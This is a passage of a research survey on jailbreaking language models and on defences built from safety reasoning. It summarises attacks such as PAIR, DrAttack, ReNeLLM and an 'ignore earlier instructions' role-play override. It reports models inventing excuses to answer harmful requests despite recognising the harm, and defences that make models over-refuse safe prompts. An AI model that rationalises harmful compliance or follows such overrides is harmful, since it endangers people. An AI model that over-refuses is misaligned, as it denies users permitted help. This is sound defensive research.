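A probe can detect information in a model's activity that the model does not use. For example, a model's activity differs between French and English prompts, so a probe could identify the language of a sum even though the answer is the same in both. Similarly, activity that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones may not influence whether the model helps. To show that it does, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the model's response changes.

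Yong and Bach compared two patterns of activity in reasoning models. They found a compliance pattern by comparing answers that helped with answers that refused, and a perceived-harm pattern by comparing verdicts of "unsafe" with verdicts of "safe". The patterns had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They then asked the models to classify harmful requests. When they weakened the compliance pattern, the models refused even to classify the requests, answering "I cannot assist". When they weakened the perceived-harm pattern, the models classified the requests as safe.

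This agrees with earlier work on ordinary chat models by Zhao and colleagues (2025), which Yong and Bach cite as finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. If so, a model can represent a request as harmful without this triggering a refusal, and a jailbreak could weaken the refusal without changing that representation. This would make the recognition gap much less puzzling.

However, these internal measurements depend heavily on how they are calculated. Yong and Bach calculated the perceived-harm pattern in two ways, from activity during the prompt and from activity during the answer. The model appeared to perceive the same harmful prompts as clearly unsafe under one calculation and as safe under the other. The two calculations agreed more on how perceived harm changed from one sentence of reasoning to the next. All of this evidence also comes from open models, most of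 them small, because outsiders can't see the internal activity of the leading commercial ones.

### Invented excuses after training on mathematics and code

A chain of thought should give a model a chance to act on harm that it recognises but would otherwise ignore. Two studies found that reasoning models often use it to explain the harm away instead. Both call this self-jailbreaking, but they define it differently.

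Yong and Bach compared nine reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning models had 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters and were further trained on subjects such as mathematics, science and code. Each model answered the StrongREJECT prompts without any jailbreak. GPT-5 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the researchers counted every score above 1 as a successful attack. Attack success rates were below 5% for the original models and 60% to 95% for the reasoning models.

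In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, the chain of thought contained at least one sentence that argued for complying. Asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defences. Other models decided that a question was hypothetical or for a story, or that the user might live in a country with different laws. None of this was in the prompts. The researchers searched the 1,000 training examples behind one model, s1.1, for phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical". They found none, so the model hadn't simply copied the habit.

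The models could still recognise the requests as harmful. When Yong and Bach asked three of them to classify the StrongREJECT prompts, they were 95% to 99% accurate, but the test again included no harmless prompts, so it could not reveal false alarms. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the models described the request as harmful or illegal in their reasoning. This figure is partly due to the method, because GPT-5 searched for the excuses using instructions that defined them as arguments by a model that clearly understands the harm.

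The excuses seem to make harmful answers more likely, although causation is harder to establish. Yong and Bach took 102 cases and had the model rewrite each excuse until it was no longer one. The original sentences raised the compliance measure by 3.1 and lowered perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacements changed each by 0.2 or less. When the researchers strengthened the perceived-harm pattern immediately after an excuse, the model refused more often. Adding the excuses to harmful prompts also made other models more likely to comply.

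But the excuses can't be the whole explanation, because at least 40% of the harmful answers had none. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the compliance measure was already much higher in s1.1-7B than in the original model. The training seems to have made the model more willing to help with any request, and that willingness may have led to some of the excuses.

Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the start with 50 examples of safety reasoning added to its 1,000 ordinary ones, and this small addition had a large effect. The table gives attack success rates for this model and for a Llama model trained the same way.

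| Prompts | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama reasoning model | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, no jailbreak | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| StrongREJECT, reworded in the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

Scores in mathematics and science didn't fall. The improvement was smaller on disguised prompts, and more data of the same kind barely helped. A model trained on all 1,000 safety examples still had an attack success rate of 21.4% on WildJailbreak. The examples dealt with openly harmful requests, and Yong and Bach suggest that training needs to include disguised ones.

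The retrained model still made excuses in its chain of thought before about 37% of its safe answers, but refused anyway. Its compliance measure had dropped, so the 50 examples may have made it less willing to comply rather than better at reasoning about harm. The researchers didn't test it for over-refusal, which is a particular worry in a less willing model. They also didn't train a comparison model on the same 50 refusals without the reasoning, so they can't tell how much the reasoning contributed.

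### Noting the harm and answering anyway

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* tested several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and three sizes of Qwen3, on 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. The researchers divided each chain of thought into three stages: noticing a risk, analysing it and deciding how to respond. One automated judge assessed whether the final answer was harmful, and another assessed whether the model had noticed the risk.

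In nearly 80% of the harmful cases, and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1, the model identified the risk but later overrode its own judgement. The automated labels correlated with the judgements of two human experts at 0.83 to 0.89. One of the experts also checked how 200 samples had been divided into stages and judged 92% of the divisions correct.

Every model most often overrode the judgement by adding a warning and answering anyway, which accounted for 57% to 59% of cases. In another 37% to 41%, the model reinterpreted the request as innocent, for example as an educational question. In the remaining 2% to 5%, the prompt's contradictory conditions confused the model.

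These categories help explain why the share is much higher than the 20% to 60% that Yong and Bach found. Yong and Bach's definition covers arguments for complying, such as an innocent motive, and doesn't mention warnings. If only the innocent reinterpretations count, the share for DeepSeek-R1 falls from 93.7% of harmful answers to about 38%, which is within Yong and Bach's range. Some of those reinterpretations may have come from the attacker, since jailbreak prompts often supply a harmless purpose.

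Harmful responses often include warnings, which is a problem for any defence that relies on recognition. A model that writes "this is dangerous, so I should include a disclaimer" has already recognised the harm and reasoned about it but still responds badly, so more recognition wouldn't help. It needs to learn that a warning doesn't make instructions for a serious crime acceptable, although a warning may be exactly right for a question about household chemicals.

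The researchers also ran the Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched off. The share of harmful answers was lower in all three:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

General reasoning made these models somewhat less safe, but the increase in failures was far too small for overriding to be the main cause. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning raised the failure rate from 30.9% to 41.5%, so it accounted for about a quarter of the final rate. In Qwen3-14B, it accounted for less than a tenth. Most of the time, a model that reasoned its way to complying would probably have complied without reasoning too. The chain of thought is useful evidence that the model recognised the harm, but it is less reliable evidence of why the model went on to help.

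The study's remedy, Chain-of-Guardrail, trains a model on corrected versions of its own reasoning. Safety Recomposition keeps the passage in which the model noticed the risk and rewrites the analysis and decision that followed. Safety Backtrack keeps the whole flawed chain of thought and adds a passage that checks and corrects it. Training then covers only the added passage and the final answer, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate the mistake. When the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on the flawed reasoning, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 22.4% of the time, instead of 8.0%.

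On Qwen3-32B, Safety Recomposition cut the attack success rate from 35.2% to 3.2% on WildJailbreak, and from 80.4% to 17.1% on prompts from the automated rewriting attack PAIR. The average score on four tests of science, mathematics and programming fell from 85.8 to 84.9. With Safety Backtrack, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 8.8% and the average test score was 83.6. The training set had about 14,000 examples, so these results don't show whether a small amount of data would work. All the training requests came from collections of harmful queries, and the evaluation didn't include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown, as it is for the 50-example model.

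### When recognition itself fails

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* found that in roughly a fifth of harmful cases, the model did not recognise the risk and treated the request as an ordinary question. The share was 6.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Llama-3.1-8B missed a third of the ReNeLLM prompts even when Ding and colleagues asked it to look for harm, and it gave harmful answers to most of the prompts it missed. DeepSeek-8B missed the risk in 55% of its WildJailbreak failures, even when given both the prompt and its own reasoning.

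Judging by the two Llama models, larger models will probably miss fewer disguised harmful requests. Size may help less when the difficulty is deciding what counts as harmful. Song and colleagues built a test set that mixes forbidden questions with harmless but sensitive ones. Probes on five models reached 69% to 79% accuracy on it, although the probes' training data included questions of the same kind. On AEGIS-2, a separate collection of safe and unsafe prompts, they reached 70% to 75%. GPT-5-mini did little better, with 76% on the first set and 80% on AEGIS-2, so the weakness isn't limited to probes or small models.

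Some of these errors may be disagreements with the people who labelled the prompts. A dedicated jailbreak classifier reached 87% on the sensitive questions but only 59% on AEGIS-2, which suggests that it had learned a definition of harm that fit one collection but not the other. A model that reasons about such prompts may likewise examine a request carefully and still draw the line between sensitive and forbidden in a different place from its developer.

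## Asking for safety reasoning in the prompt

A developer can try to make a model act on the harm it recognises by adding instructions to the prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so if attacks then succeed less often, the model must already have been able to resist them. In many tests, such instructions have sharply reduced how often attacks succeed. They also make models refuse more harmless requests, which their designers mostly missed in their own tests.

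### From reminders to analysis

Self-Reminder surrounds the user's prompt with instructions to be responsible, without asking the model for any analysis. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 1,000 prompts that combined 50 jailbreaks with 20 harmful questions. The attack success rate fell from 66.4% to 28.1% on ChatGPT and from 48.3% to 7.2% on GPT-4, but only from 64.5% to 51.6% on Vicuna-13B, an early open model.

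The researchers argued that a reminder does not make clear what the model should do when safety and helpfulness conflict. Their method, Goal Prioritization, uses a prompt that puts safety first and includes two examples, a harmless question answered helpfully and a harmful one refused. The model must write short "internal thoughts" about whether answering would break the rule before it writes its final response. A developer can hide these thoughts from users. Attack success fell to 3.6% on ChatGPT and 3.1% on GPT-4. Weaker models, which follow instructions less reliably, improved less. On Vicuna-7B, attack success fell from 57.8% to 35.0%.

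Intention Analysis (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) takes two rounds. The model first states the essential intention of the prompt, with attention to safety, ethics and law. It then answers with that intention in mind, under an instruction to follow its safety policy strictly. Across five attacks, average success on Vicuna-7B fell from 79.0% to 2.9%, compared with 48.0% for Self-Reminder. A version that needs less computation puts both steps in one prompt. On one set of attacks, it worked almost as well for Vicuna-7B, with attack success of 5.5%, compared with 0.3% for two rounds. But it barely helped the weaker ChatGLM-6B, where attack success was 45.8% with no defence, 39.0% with one round and 6.1% with two.

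SelfDefend, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in full in *SELFDEFEND*, gives the analysis to a second copy of the model, which checks the request while the first copy answers it. The system releases the answer only if the second copy replies "No", meaning it found no problem. Otherwise the user gets a refusal that names the harmful part. Because software enforces the verdict, the system can't recognise an attack and then help with it anyway. In this respect SelfDefend is an outside filter, although the same model can both answer and check.

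### How much the written analysis contributes

All three methods that ask for analysis also include other instructions or safeguards, so their results don't show that the analysis itself helped. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this by removing the internal thoughts from Goal Prioritization and keeping the rest. The attack success rate on ChatGPT rose from 3.6% to 10.5%. The rule and examples therefore accounted for most of the fall from 66.4%, and the thoughts cut the remaining rate by about two thirds.

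The thoughts helped most against role-play, cutting successful attacks from 40 to 4 out of 160 when the prompt assigned the model a single character. They didn't help against encoded or scrambled requests, where 2 of 80 attacks succeeded with the thoughts and none without, but with so few successes, there was almost no room for improvement.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues replaced the models' written intentions with a placeholder or random words. The attack success rate on a set of role-play jailbreaks stayed below 10% even when they replaced every intention. Correct intentions gave better results, so the content of the analysis had some effect, but much of the protection must have come from something else. The researchers credit the format of the exchange, and the second instruction, to exclude unsafe content, is another likely source.

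A correct analysis also doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Vicuna-7B and MPT-30B-Chat identified the intention behind nearly all the prompts in another set of attacks, but Vicuna-7B then gave harmful answers to 0.3% of them and MPT-30B-Chat to 19.3%.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested two prompts for the second copy of the model in SelfDefend. With the direct prompt, the copy identifies which part of the request breaks the safety policy. With the intention prompt, it summarises the request's true purpose in one sentence and then judges the summary. The table gives average attack success across ten attacks, calculated from the published figures.

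| Model | No defence | Direct prompt | Intention prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 59.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4 | 31.5% | 5.0% | 9.4% |

GPT-3.5 had to write out the intention before it could judge most of these attacks, while GPT-4 did slightly better without writing it out. Stronger models may therefore gain less from writing down the analysis. However, the intention prompt also included two worked examples, which could explain part of its advantage on GPT-3.5. Neither prompt helped GPT-3.5 much against DrAttack, which breaks a request into harmless-looking pieces. DrAttack succeeded 78% of the time with no defence and 71% with the intention prompt.

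### SAGE: two checks and a rule

Ding and colleagues designed SAGE to close the recognition gap. Its prompt has three parts:

1. A check of meaning, in which the model looks for harmful content, whether open or implied, and for attempts to get round its ethical guidelines.
2. A check of task structure, in which it breaks a nested request into its components and looks for harmful content inside an innocent task.
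3. A response rule. If the model finds any harmful element, it must refuse and give a specific reason. If the request is completely safe, it must help.

The second check targets harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as completing ReNeLLM's half-finished tables. The response rule is for models that identify a request as harmful but still answer it.

SAGE doesn't require the model to write out either check. An ordinary chat model can go straight to its refusal or answer, which saves time but means it may produce no readable safety reasoning first. SAGE's results are therefore good evidence that instructions can make a model use its risk awareness, but weak evidence that it must write out its reasoning to do so. DeepSeek-R1 is an exception because it writes a chain of thought anyway. With SAGE, its average success rate for four attacks fell from 84% to 0%, and the researchers report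 that its reasoning consistently identified the harmful content.

The main experiment applied seven attacks to 50 harmful requests on three small open models. The researchers searched the answers for refusal phrases and had GPT-4o grade each answer's harm from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives average attack success, measured by phrase matching.

| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | Intention Analysis | Goal Prioritization | SAGE |
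|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 74% | 50% | 49% | 16% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 43% | 41% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 25% | 23% | 22% | 1% |

The other three models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were tested against only two of the seven attacks. SAGE cut the attack success rate from 97%, 85% and 13% to 0% on all three, but Goal Prioritization, an older and simpler prompt, did almost as well, with 1%, 0% and 0%.

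The comparison is also unfair to Intention Analysis. Ding and colleagues used a one-step prompt and told the model it need not explain the intention. Their prompt resembles the one-step version that had barely helped ChatGLM-6B, so the two-step method might have scored much better than 41% on Qwen2.5-7B.

Phrase matching probably makes SAGE look better than it was on Gemma-2-9B. Against GPTFuzzer, which generates variations on human-written jailbreaks, phrase matching counted 9 of 50 answers (18%) as successful attacks. But the average harm score was 2.74, and it could not have been higher than 1.72 if the other 41 answers had all scored 1. For the average to reach 2.74, at least 22 answers must have scored above 1, so at least 13 contained both a refusal phrase and some harmful content. The list of phrases includes "As an AI", which can easily appear in an answer that goes on to help.

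### Removing the checks or the rule

Ding and colleagues then removed either the two checks or the response rule. They tested these versions on two attacks, ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks. The table gives average attack success, with the average harm score in brackets.

| Model | No defence | Full SAGE | Without the checks | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
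| Gemma-2-9B | 98% (4.45) | 0% (1.00) | 84% (3.58) | 87% (2.05) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% (4.78) | 0% (1.05) | 28% (2.01) | 58% (2.48) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% (4.55) | 2% (1.13) | 35% (2.12) | 15% (1.72) |

On Gemma-2-9B, removing either the checks or the response rule seems to restore most of the attacks' success, and the researchers conclude that both are essential. The harm scores support this conclusion much more strongly for the checks than for the rule. With CodeAttack and no response rule, phrase matching counted 86% of Gemma's answers as successful attacks, but the average harm score across all its answers was 1.16. If the scores were whole numbers, at least 42 of the 50 answers received the lowest score, 1, including at least 35 that phrase matching had counted as successes. The model probably carried out the checks and described the danger without using any of the listed refusal phrases.

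The rule still made a difference against ReNeLLM. Without it, Gemma's answers had an average harm score of 2.94, and the model gave some harmful help even with instructions to look for hidden harm. But by harm score, the checks mattered more than the rule for Gemma and Llama, and less for Qwen.

### The cost that ordinary tests missed

The reported losses of helpfulness from these methods were mostly small. With SAGE, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 72% to 71%, and its mathematics score stayed at 93%. The average rating of its ordinary answers, out of 5, fell from 4.58 to 4.39, with the largest drop in depth (4.10 to 3.78). Goal Prioritization lowered helpfulness more in the same experiment, with 61% on MMLU and an answer rating of 3.92.

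In September 2026, Mia and colleagues published an independent comparison of 16 defences, including three of these prompts. They measured over-refusal on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, counting both full and partial refusals. The table shows the rates.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Goal Prioritization | 17.6% | 7.2% |
| Self-Reminder | 22.0% | 4.8% |
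| Intention Analysis | 32.4% | 23.2% |

With Intention Analysis, Llama refused 81 of the 250 safe prompts at least in part, up from 20 without it. Mia and colleagues ran the models as part of an agent system with tools, so the rates might differ somewhat in a plain chat.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues concluded that Intention Analysis did not significantly reduce helpfulness. They measured helpfulness with MMLU, a test of truthfulness, and AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests. On Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model in the table, MMLU fell by only 1.4 points. But these tests contain few questions that look dangerous, so they can easily miss over-refusal. Even so, the share of Llama-3-8B's AlpacaEval answers that the judge preferred to a reference model's fell from 78.8% to 69.6%, which was a warning sign.

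Zhang, Yang and colleagues also used everyday requests, and compared the answers with those of an older OpenAI model. On one set of requests, ChatGPT won 97% of comparisons without Goal Prioritization and 96% with it, but a model that wins nearly every comparison can give noticeably worse answers and still win. On another set, Goal Prioritization lowered ChatGPT's win rate from 96.3% to 87.5% and Vicuna-7B's from 72.5% to 50.0%. The researchers acknowledged a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested SelfDefend on 805 AlpacaEval requests. With GPT-4 and the direct prompt, the share of requests answered fell from 97.3% to 94.6%, but this is again weak evidence about harmless requests that sound alarming.

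It isn't clear that analysis causes the extra refusals. Self-Reminder includes no instruction to analyze the prompt, yet it caused more over-refusal than Goal Prioritization on Llama and only slightly less on Qwen. Perhaps the example of a harmless question with a helpful answer limits over-refusal under Goal Prioritization, while an instruction to find the real intention behind a prompt makes the model more likely to wrongly infer a harmful one. These experiments didn't test this explanation.

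The drawbacks also vary with the model. On Qwen3.5-4B, Self-Reminder doubled over-refusal but raised the average rating of answers to the safe prompts from 76.4% to 81.6%. Intention Analysis increased that model's response time from 72 to 165 seconds, but added only about two seconds on Llama.

SAGE was not among the 16 defences, and Ding and colleagues did not test it for over-refusal, so we don't know how often it refuses harmless questions that sound alarming. Its prompt is a reason for concern because it tells the model to refuse if it finds "any harmful elements" and to help only if the request is "completely safe". It is unclear how the model should treat a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A good MMLU score wouldn't rule out over-refusal, since Intention Analysis also kept most of its score.

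### A risk analysis from outside the model

These prompts rely on the model to find the harm. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate program to analyze the request first. The program either blocks the request or passes it to the protected model with a short risk report in front. In the simpler version, a small guard model assigns a safety label and a risk category in one pass. In the other, an agent gathers evidence with several tools, such as keyword searches and classifiers, before writing a longer report.

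The table shows results for the final answers of one reasoning model, Qwen3-Thinking. The researchers measured attack success by checking the answers for refusal phrases. They also had another model grade harm from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5, and these scores are in brackets. The agent in this table used DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Attack | No defence | Guard model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| False citations (DarkCite) | 82% (1.00) | 20% (1.01) | 7% (1.00) |
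| Disguised text (DRA) | 98% (3.18) | 67% (2.33) | 1% (1.00) |
| Story in one turn | 75% (2.04) | 46% (1.23) | 7% (1.04) |
| Story over several turns | 100% (2.26) | 69% (1.34) | 54% (1.39) |
| Hijacked reasoning (AutoRAN) | 88% (2.77) | 70% (1.30) | 54% (1.05) |

The agent was far better than the guard model against disguised text. The DarkCite and AutoRAN results are harder to interpret because the success rate and the harm score disagree. DarkCite appears to succeed 82% of the time against the undefended model, but its harm score of 1.00 means that the grader found the answers harmless, so the defence prevented no harm by lowering the success rate by 75 points. The agent seems to stop fewer than half of the AutoRAN attacks, but almost all the remaining answers were harmless. Multi-turn stories remained a problem by both measures.

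These figures combine requests that the system blocked with requests that the model answered after reading a report, so they can't show how often a report changed the model's answer. In one example, an attacker asked about identity theft while pretending to design a lesson. The guard model labelled the request safe, and the protected model praised it as educational. When the agent flagged the same request as suspicious, the protected model focused on prevention and detection instead. A report can evidently influence the answer, but a wrong one can leave the model as vulnerable as before. Xu, Chang and colleagues report no tests on harmless requests, so it is also unclear how often a false alarm would lead to a refusal.

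### What prompting shows about existing risk awareness

With a few sentences of instructions in its prompt, Qwen2.5-7B went from resisting a third of the attacks that researchers had prepared in advance to resisting nearly all of them. This required no new knowledge, because the model could already recognise most of these prompts as harmful and could already refuse requests. Without the instructions, it did not reliably refuse the prompts it could recognise as harmful.

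It is much less certain that the instructions also improve the model's judgement, because a prompt that only made a model quicker to refuse would lower attack success too. None of these studies tested harmless requests in the same disguises, which would have helped separate better judgement from more frequent refusal. With Intention Analysis, Llama refused nearly a third of XSTest's safe prompts, which suggests that the method works partly by making the model quicker to refuse, at least for Llama.

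An attacker's text can also override safety instructions in the prompt. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) reports that one-step Intention Analysis performed poorly against complex jailbreaks from AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, because the attack could cancel the instruction to analyse it. In one example, the attacker told the model to ignore earlier instructions and play a character without restrictions. However, Mia and colleagues found that Intention Analysis stopped every AutoDAN attack on Llama-3.1-8B. SelfDefend offers some protection by keeping the check separate from the answer, but its second copy of the model still has to read the attacker's text and could follow the instructions in it.

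## Training on written examples of safety reasoning

Training can change a model's weights so that it examines risky requests without being told to, so an attacker has no safety instruction to cancel. In the studies below, the most successful versions of this training cut the average jailbreak success rate from 27–69% to 4–11%. The effect on ordinary reasoning ability ranged from almost nothing to a loss of 39 percentage points, and much of that variation seems to come from how researchers carried out the training.

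### The basic recipe

Researchers start with a collection of requests, some harmful and some harmless. A model writes a chain of thought and an answer for each one, usually under instructions to consider possible harm. A safety classifier removes examples with unsafe text, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches the target model to reproduce the rest. For *N* examples, each with a request *x*, reasoning *r* and an answer *a*, the training minimises

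L = −(1/N) Σ log P(r, a | x)

The loss L falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the written reasoning and answer. It measures only how closely the model imitates the examples, not whether their reasoning is sound or their answers follow from it, so a model can learn the examples' mistakes too.

A stronger model often writes the examples for a weaker one, which researchers call distillation. The dataset in *SafeChain* (2025) has 40,000 distilled examples, about 22,000 harmless and 18,000 harmful. Roughly half of each kind imitate the style of a jailbreak. STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, whose reasoning refers to written safety policies, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment. SafePath trains on even less text. It teaches a model to begin its reasoning about a harmful prompt with a short safety phrase and leaves the rest unconstrained.

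### Labelling each step

Reasoning-to-Defend teaches ordinary chat models to judge their own reasoning as they write it. Zhu and colleagues had a DeepSeek reasoning model answer 52,000 everyday requests and 520 harmful ones, and end each reasoning step with one of three labels. "Safe" means the step raises no concern, "unsafe" means it has gone wrong and the model should change course, and "rethink" means something looks suspicious and the model should look for a safe way to respond. The DeepSeek model mostly chose "rethink", so the researchers used a safety classifier to assign more precise labels.

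The training adds two losses together. One is the imitation loss above. The other, contrastive pivot optimisation, applies only to the labels:

L = −log σ(log P(correct label) − log P(opposite label))

This simplifies to

L = −log [P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(opposite))]

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and the opposite label 0.2, the fraction is 0.75. The loss approaches zero as the opposite label's probability becomes negligible. Under the imitation loss, a label is one word among hundreds, so a model could copy the style of the reasoning well and still get the labels wrong. The second loss penalises those errors directly.

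Zhu and colleagues trained six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. The table gives average attack success across the models, calculated from the published figures. Erase-and-Check is an outside filter that uses a safety classifier to check the prompt.

| Attack | No defence | Erase-and-Check | Reasoning-to-Defend | Worst result with Reasoning-to-Defend |
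|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (automated rewriting) | 52% | 24% | 3% | 11% (Mistral-7B) |
| GCG (optimised text) | 61% | 21% | 1% | 5% (Mistral-7B) |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 71% | 22% | 12% | 37% (Vicuna-7B) |
| All three | 61% | 22% | 5% | |

Vicuna-7B is an important exception, since the attack succeeded 37% of the time on the trained model but 23% with the filter. The trained models also did better on average than the DeepSeek model that wrote their examples, on which the three attacks succeeded 21% of the time. The DeepSeek model wrote those examples under safety instructions but is listed in the comparison without a defence, so the training may have taught the models to use by default the safety reasoning that the DeepSeek model used only when instructed.

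To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers retrained four of the models without the second loss, then without the labels as well.

| Training | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Reasoning without labels | 22% |
| Reasoning with labels, imitation loss only | 15% |
| Reasoning with labels, both losses | 7% |

The unlabelled reasoning examples produced about 70% of the total fall. On Vicuna-7B, though, they cut the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks only from 92% to 82%, and adding the labels and the second loss cut it further to 37%. As with Yong and Bach's 50 safety examples, no comparison model was trained on the same refusals without the reasoning, so training on refusals alone may explain part of the 70%.

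The 5% may be too low for two other reasons. The attacks on JailbreakBench were prepared against other models and then transferred. JailbreakBench also took some of its requests from AdvBench, which supplied the 520 harmful training requests, and Zhu and colleagues don't report removing duplicates. On HarmBench, PAIR and another automated attack, AutoDAN, still succeeded about 10% of the time.

The labels can also be wrong. One jailbreak was disguised as a request for a security researcher's blog post about flaws in cash machines, and the trained model wrote the post and labelled its harmful parts "safe". The model made the opposite mistake on a harmless question about how to "strangle" options, an ordinary trading strategy. It recalled the strategy, but then raised insider trading as a concern, labelled that step "unsafe" and refused.

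Zhu and colleagues found that Llama and the two Vicuna models, which are derived from Llama, tended to over-refuse XSTest's safe prompts after training. Qwen and Mistral models complied about as often as before, with Qwen2.5-14B complying 4.8 percentage points more often. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't lead to over-refusal, but their results support this only for some models.

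### A safety check between reasoning and answer

Safe Trigger is a method for models that already reason. It builds on the latent safety awareness that Miao and colleagues found when models re-read their own failures. The method inserts a safety analysis between the chain of thought and the final answer, but only if the request looks risky. The analysis examines the core of the request, checks whether the earlier reasoning gave the risk enough weight, and gives guidance for the answer.

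The model writes its own training examples. It first answers a request in the usual way. For harmful and jailbreak requests, the researchers then show it the request and its reasoning and ask for a safety analysis and a new answer. These examples contain the original reasoning, the analysis and the new answer. Examples for ordinary requests have no analysis, so the model also learns when to leave it out. The training set has 10,000 examples each of ordinary, harmful and jailbreak requests.

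This stage still left cases where the model wrote an analysis and then gave a harmful answer. The second stage uses preference optimisation on another 20,000 jailbreak prompts. The model writes four responses to each, and a scoring rule ranks them:

- A safe answer with an analysis scores highest, with extra points if the reasoning and the analysis dealt with safety thoroughly.
- A safe answer without an analysis comes next.
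- A harmful answer with an analysis scores lower.
- A harmful answer without one scores zero.

Training uses only the best and worst responses to each prompt, and only if their scores differ enough.

Miao and colleagues compared Safe Trigger with STAR-1 and SafePath on four reasoning models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The general score is the average score on three tests, which cover science questions, reading comprehension and common sense.

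| Training | Harmful answers to open requests | Jailbreak success | General score | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.22% | 27.21% | 0.7654 | 3.50% |
| STAR-1 | 10.26% | 22.75% | 0.7421 | 5.10% |
| SafePath | 10.72% | 19.95% | 0.735 | 7.00% |
| Safe Trigger, first stage | 5.70% | 11.71% | 0.7645 | 4.20% |
| Safe Trigger, both stages | 3.63% | 7.79% | 0.7637 | 3.60% |

The paper's summary table gives SafePath a general score of 0.6843, but the detailed results for the four models average 0.735. This report uses the second figure, which means SafePath lowered general ability by about three points rather than the eight implied by the summary table.

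Safe Trigger has the best overall results, but it was trained on 50,000 requests, compared with STAR-1's 1,000. Of those, 30,000 came from WildJailbreak, which also supplied one of the three jailbreak tests. On WildJailbreak's separate test prompts, Safe Trigger reduced average attack success from 40% to 17%, though SafePath did slightly better for two of the four models. Familiarity with WildJailbreak can't explain the whole result, because average attack success also fell from about 21% to 3% on the other two attacks, one of which uses persuasion and the other a long list of examples of compliance.

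The trained models wrote the analysis for nearly all harmful and jailbreak prompts and almost never for general ones. For some of XSTest's safe prompts, they wrote it, concluded that the request was harmless and answered. Safety-aware reasoning should work this way, and this may be why over-refusal barely changed on average. However, over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 6.8% on the largest model, and XSTest can miss other modest increases.

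### Drafting an answer in private

A disguised request can look harmless until someone tries to answer it. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called Answer-Then-Check. The model first summarizes the answer it would give in one to five sentences. It then checks the summary against its safety policies and either answers in full or refuses. The user sees only the full answer or the refusal.

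Safety-trained models usually refuse to write harmful drafts, so the researchers had an "uncensored" model, one without refusal training, answer the harmful requests. Another model summarised the answers, and a third explained which policy each summary broke. The resulting dataset has about 80,000 examples, of which 29,072 are harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. These teach the model being trained that an odd format alone doesn't make a request dangerous.

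The table gives attack success on Llama-3.1-8B, with Llama Guard as the judge. The comparison model learned from 262,000 WildJailbreak examples without the draft and check.

| Attack | No added training | WildJailbreak training | Answer-Then-Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, written against the tested model | 74% | 67% | 30% |
| PAIR, written against GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 55% | 10% |
| TAP (branching search for rewrites) | 58% | 40% | 15% |
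| ReNeLLM (disguised tasks) | 34% | 32% | 12% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 35% | 24% | 3% |
| GPTFuzzer (varied templates) | 86% | 6% | 4% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 48% | 2% | 1% |

The two PAIR rows show how much stronger a defence can look when it is tested with transferred attacks. After Answer-Then-Check training, prompts written against another model succeeded 10% of the time, while prompts written against the trained model itself succeeded 30% of the time. The measured rate also depends on the judge, since the HarmBench classifier gave only 10% for the prompts written against the trained model.

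Some of the improvement came from training on the same types of attack, because the training data included PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer prompts. When Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on only the WildJailbreak prompts, with the draft and check, the average attack success rate was 25%. It was 10% with the full dataset and 35% with the larger WildJailbreak set, which lacked the draft and check. But GPTFuzzer attacks succeeded 31% of the time against the model trained on only the WildJailbreak prompts with the draft and check, and 1% of the time against the model trained on the larger set.

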